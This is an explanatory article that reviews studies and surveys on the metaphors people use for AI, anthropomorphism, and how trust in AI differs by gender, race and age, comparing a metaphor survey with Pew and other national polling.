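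Their own regression only partly supports this advice. "God" is associated with higher trust and adoption, but the coefficient of "genie" for trust is close to zero, like that of "tool". People who gave "genie" as their metaphor were also slightly less willing to adopt AI than their other answers would predict. This isn't so surprising, since some of them meant it as a warning about a genie that obeys "no matter the consequences".

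*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) came closer to testing the advice. Chen, Kim and colleagues showed 470 people either no video or one of three short videos, which presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The companion video made people more likely to attribute mental capacities such as having intentions to the models, but the average rating rose only from 2.40 to 2.76 on a seven-point scale. Trust was highest among people who saw the tool video, at 4.77 out of 7, compared with 4.31 among those who saw the companion video.

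Calling AI a tool may not make people trust it less, because people generally expect tools to work. But the tool video also explained which tasks language models are good for, and that information may have raised trust by itself.

Less trust isn't necessarily better. The metaphor survey measured how much people trusted AI, not whether they trusted it too much. A respondent who strongly agrees that AI is accurate may be gullible, or may use it for things it does well. To tell which is true, researchers have to compare people's trust with the AI's performance.

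Chen and colleagues did something like this in a second experiment with 604 people. After the videos, participants answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, whose answers were sometimes wrong and sometimes self-contradictory. People agreed with Theta about three-quarters of the time, and the video they had watched did not significantly change that overall rate. They agreed at least as often when Theta was wrong as when it was right, so there was plenty of misplaced trust that a better metaphor could have reduced.

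People who watched the machine video, which explained how the models produce text, accepted 57% of the self-contradictory answers, compared with 62% across all the groups. This may reflect healthy suspicion, but half of the self-contradictory answers reached the right conclusion, so rejecting them wasn't always the right choice.

Other reasons to avoid human-like language don't depend on trust. Bender and Inie (2026), in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, argue that such language hides what software does and who is responsible for it. They would replace "ChatGPT assisted students" with "the students used ChatGPT", and "speech recognition" with "automatic transcription". They also object to calling a program a "tutor", because this presents the program as doing a tutor's job and devalues human tutors. Like Cheng and colleagues, they recommend describing these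 systems as tools that people use.

Much of this is good advice for anyone who wants to write clearly. "The students used ChatGPT" is shorter than many of the alternatives and makes clear who did what. Bender and Inie both worked on the 2024 experiment with the invented products. Its null result doesn't weaken this part of their argument, because a description can be misleading even if it doesn't make people favor the product.

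The claim about responsibility is easier to test, but it has less support so far. Hou and colleagues asked people to rank the user, the developer and the AI by their responsibility for various harms. Human-like wording didn't noticeably shift the blame from the developer to the AI. Some of Bender and Inie's substitutes also seem unlikely to catch on, such as "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator" for "AI agent". A hammer is an imperfect comparison for software that can book a flight, which is partly why people use words like "agent" and "assistant".

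In her Barcelona talk in September 2025, Cheng was more open to other metaphors than the paper's advice was. According to AIhub, she said the next step for research was to find new metaphors that are human-like enough to be intuitive but don't encourage over-reliance, deception or emotional dependence. That seems to fit the evidence better than settling on "tool" now. Researchers could test candidates by assigning them at random and checking whether people got better at accepting an AI's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. To study emotional dependence, they would need to follow people for weeks or months, because a quiz with a fictional chatbot can't measure it.

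## Which groups trust AI more, and what do other surveys show?

In Cheng and colleagues' survey, women, non-white people and older people gave more human-like metaphors for AI, but only non-white and older people trusted it more.

| Group | Compared with | Human-likeness | Warmth | Competence | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women and non-binary people | men | higher | lower | lower | lower |
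| Non-white respondents | white respondents | higher | higher | higher | higher |
| Aged 38 and over | aged 18–37 | higher | no significant difference | lower | higher |

Willingness to adopt AI followed the same pattern as trust. Among non-white respondents, Black respondents in particular reported high trust and willingness.

So anthropomorphism alone can't explain why some groups trust AI more than others. If it did, women would trust AI more than men do. Warmth and competence better explain the differences by gender and race, where the group whose metaphors were warmer and more competent also trusted AI more. They don't explain the age difference, because older people's metaphors were no warmer than younger people's and were less competent.

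The results on race and age surprised the researchers because earlier work had found that race didn't predict attitudes to AI and that older people trusted it less.

### Who said "genie"?

Women and non-binary people were more likely than men to compare AI to a robot or a genie, while men more often chose "teacher", "search engine" or "computer". Non-white respondents more often said "genie" or "god", while white respondents more often said "search engine". People aged 38 and over more often said "friend", and younger people more often said "search engine", "genie", "mirror", "animal" or "child".

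Cheng and colleagues suggest that these choices may reflect how much control people feel they have over AI, since a genie has magical powers and a search engine is a limited tool that its user directs. They also worry that people who expect magic will rely on AI too much. But women and younger people both favoured "genie" and both trusted AI less, so using the word is a poor sign of excessive trust.

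Some of the differences may be due to chance. The researchers tested 20 metaphors in each of three comparisons, and 16 of the 60 tests were significant at the 5% level; chance alone would produce about three. The results for "god" by race and "genie" by age were significant at the 5% level but not at stricter levels, so they are among the less certain.

The paper's appendix also lists the "top three" metaphors for eight combinations of race and gender, but the table is easy to misread. For Hispanic women, "unexplored realm" comes first, though it made up just 2% of all answers, and "thief" is also in the top three, though only 57 people in the whole study gave that kind of answer. The table probably ranks metaphors by how over-represented they are in each group, so a handful of people could have put "thief" on the list. It also puts "genie" in the top three for white men, which is odd because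 the main results associate "genie" with women and non-white people.

### How big are the gaps?

In the full regression, women and non-binary people scored 0.22 points lower on trust than otherwise similar men, on a scale from 1 to 5. This mostly describes women, since only 226 respondents were non-binary. Trust is the average of three answers, so the gap is equivalent to two-thirds of women answering one question one step lower than men. Non-white respondents scored 0.13 points higher than white ones.

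The coefficient for age is 0.38, which looks like the largest of the three, but it covers the whole age range. Respondents were between 18 and 98. If the researchers rescaled age over those 80 years, a difference of 40 years corresponds to

$$0.38\times\frac{40}{80}=0.19$$

points of trust. A 60-year-old would therefore score about 0.19 higher than a comparable 20-year-old, slightly less than the gap between men and women.

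These gaps remain after the regression controls for people's metaphors. Women still scored 0.22 points lower than men whose metaphors belonged to the same group and were equally human-like, warm and competent. Cheng and colleagues say that differences in metaphors help explain why women trust AI less. They may explain part of the gap, but the paper doesn't report its size before controlling for metaphors, so we can't tell how much.

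The differences in human-likeness seem to be very small. The paper charts them without exact figures, but it gives significance levels, which limit how large they can be. The age difference is significant at the 5% level but not at the 1% level. With nearly 12,000 people in two groups of roughly equal size, that implies a gap of about 0.04 standard deviations. If about a quarter of all metaphors are human-like, this is similar to the gap between 25% and 27%. The gender difference is only a little larger.

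### Do national surveys find the same gaps?

Most national surveys measure what people expect from AI or how they feel about it, rather than whether they think its output is accurate and safe, so you can compare the direction of the gaps between groups but not their size.

In February 2026, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues asked 5,119 adults what effect AI would have over the next 20 years (*Americans and AI 2026*). They conducted the survey for Pew Research Center, which recruits its panel at random. Their question resembles one of the three trust questions in the metaphor survey, on whether AI will have a positive effect on most people.

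Women were again more pessimistic than men. Among women, 43% expected AI to be bad for society and 11% expected it to be good, compared with 36% and 22% of men. Women were almost as likely as men to use chatbots (47% against 50%), whereas in 2024 men had been 11 percentage points ahead. So the gap in attitudes probably doesn't exist only because fewer women have tried chatbots, though men were still more likely to use them every day.

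Race is more complicated. Gottfried and colleagues also asked about AI's effect on people personally:

| Group | Positive | Negative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 21% | 33% | 18% |
| Black | 20% | 26% | 27% |
| Hispanic | 23% | 26% | 24% |
| Asian (English speakers) | 41% | 20% | 10% |

(The remaining people mostly expected equally positive and negative effects.)

Black adults were less negative than white adults but no more positive, and more of them were unsure. This only weakly supports the finding that Black Americans trust AI more. Asian adults were much more optimistic than everyone else, even after the researchers controlled for gender, age, income and education. Grouping all non-white people together, as the regression on metaphors does, hides these differences.

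The age result conflicts with national polling from the same period. Pew Research Center has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. These are the shares who were more concerned:

| Age | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
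| 50–64 | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

When the metaphor survey was running, older Americans were far more worried about AI than younger ones. This doesn't strictly contradict the survey's result, since someone can think that AI gives accurate answers and still dislike having more of it around. But the few people over 65 in the metaphor survey, all users of a paid-survey website, were probably also unusual for their age.

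Another online study did find the same age pattern. Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026), in *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, told 1,485 American adults they would be using a system that could answer questions. The participants then submitted 20 ready-made questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking, and rated the prepared answers. People aged 18 to 26 rated the system as less human-like and less trustworthy than the older groups did.

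The difference was mainly between the youngest group and everyone else, so trust didn't rise steadily with age. The oldest participants, aged 58 to 77, rated individual answers as less accurate than average. The birth years Cohn and colleagues give for each generation suggest they collected the data around 2023, when Pew was finding young people less worried than their elders. So the conflict between trust and concern may be real, at least among people who take part in online studies.

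By 2026 the age gap in concern about AI had mostly closed, because young people had become more worried. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that, for the first time, a majority of under-30s were more concerned than excited. In the February survey, 48% of under-30s expected AI to be bad for society, compared with 35% of people aged 65 and over. The claim that older people view AI more favourably fits these figures better than it fitted national opinion in 2024.

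### Are some groups at greater risk?

Cheng and colleagues argue that women and non-binary people, non-white people and older people face a higher risk of harm from human-like AI, because these groups use more human-like metaphors for AI. These harms include over-reliance, deception, dehumanization and stereotyping. The researchers infer the risk from the metaphors, since the survey didn't measure whether anyone had relied on a wrong answer or been deceived.

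For women, the argument about over-reliance runs into the study's own finding that they trust AI less.

The argument is more plausible for older and non-white respondents, who did trust AI more, but human-likeness can explain very little of the difference. Its coefficient for trust is 0.24. If the regression counted each metaphor as either human-like or not, a group that gave 10 percentage points more human-like metaphors than another would gain only 0.024 points of trust from them, less than a fifth of the gap between white and non-white respondents.

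Experiments don't show a firmer link between human-likeness and trust. The systematic review *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* covers five studies of anthropomorphism, with an average of 197 participants. Four were experiments, and several of these found that human-like features affected trust only under certain conditions or not at all. In the fifth study, people who saw their own voice assistant as more human-like trusted its integrity more, but they may have seen it that way because they already liked it.

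Cohn and colleagues came closer to testing whether human-like AI sways older people more than younger people. They gave some participants text alone and others text with a synthetic voice. The voice made the system seem more human-like and its answers seem more accurate, but it had about the same effect in every generation.

However, Cohn and colleagues review an earlier study of self-driving cars in which older adults lowered their trust less than younger adults did when the car was unreliable. This is more direct evidence of over-reliance than any metaphor is, although trusting a car is quite different from trusting a chatbot.

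Risk also depends on how people use AI, and young people are more exposed. Gottfried and colleagues found that 66% of under-30s used chatbots, compared with 23% of people aged 65 and over. One in five under-30s had turned to a chatbot for emotional support or advice, about twice the share among people aged 30 to 49, and the share was even smaller among older people. This doesn't fit Cheng and colleagues' suggestion that older people, who more often called AI a friend, may see companionship as its main use. Women were slightly more likely than men to seek emotional support from chatbots, so the worry about emotional dependence is slightly better supported for women.

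Cheng and colleagues also cite research showing that AI systems often work less well for non-white users and can repeat racial stereotypes. This is a better reason to expect unequal harm. If a group gets worse results and trusts them more, more of its trust is misplaced, whatever metaphors its members use.

### If the metaphors were warm, why are Americans so worried?

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), on the website Our World in Data, compares five surveys conducted in 2026 by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac University, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos. In every survey, more people were negative about AI than positive. In Pew's, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned.

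The wording of a survey question affects how many people appear optimistic about AI. In Pew's survey, 9% gave the optimistic answer and 37% chose a middle answer. When Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm or more good, 55% said harm and 34% said good. Pew's 9% therefore doesn't mean that hardly anyone sees benefits in AI.

Roser included only surveys of randomly chosen people, because polls that anyone can sign up for can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, but Pew found 3% when it asked a random sample the same question. The metaphor survey would not have qualified, since its participants came from Prolific, which people join themselves.

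But even a perfect sample could have produced positive metaphors and negative opinions, because the surveys asked different questions. The metaphor survey asked, "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?", so people described what AI does, such as finding information or completing tasks. Someone can compare AI to a personal assistant because it does what they ask, and still be afraid that it will take their job.

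Gottfried and colleagues found mixed views of AI within a single survey. Three in ten adults said chatbots helped their productivity, and only 5% said chatbots hurt it. Yet 40% expected AI to be bad for society, and 16% expected it to be good.

Americans were already both worried about AI and using warm metaphors for it during the metaphor survey. In 2023, more people were concerned than excited about AI in every age group Pew surveyed, even among under-30s (42% to 17%). Attitudes in both surveys became more favorable over the following year. Trust in the metaphor survey rose by about 0.16 points between May 2023 and August 2024, controlling for the other variables in the regression, and the share of people who told Pew they were more concerned than excited fell by one to three percentage points in each age group.

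Since then, opinion has worsened mainly among the young. Jobs are probably part of the reason. Pew found that 73% of under-30s expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades, up from 61% in 2024, according to Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026).

None of this shows whether people's metaphors have changed since August 2024. More people might now call AI a thief, a category that included stealing jobs as well as art. Or they might still call it an assistant and worry because it has become such a good one. Colder metaphors also can't be inferred from falling trust, because the two are only loosely connected.

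In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues asked which technology first comes to mind when people think of AI, the closest question in these national surveys to the one about metaphors. About three in ten people named chatbots, roughly one in ten mentioned robots or science fiction, and only 3% or 4% said search engines. But naming a technology is different from making a comparison, and Pew had never asked the question before, so there are no earlier figures for comparison.
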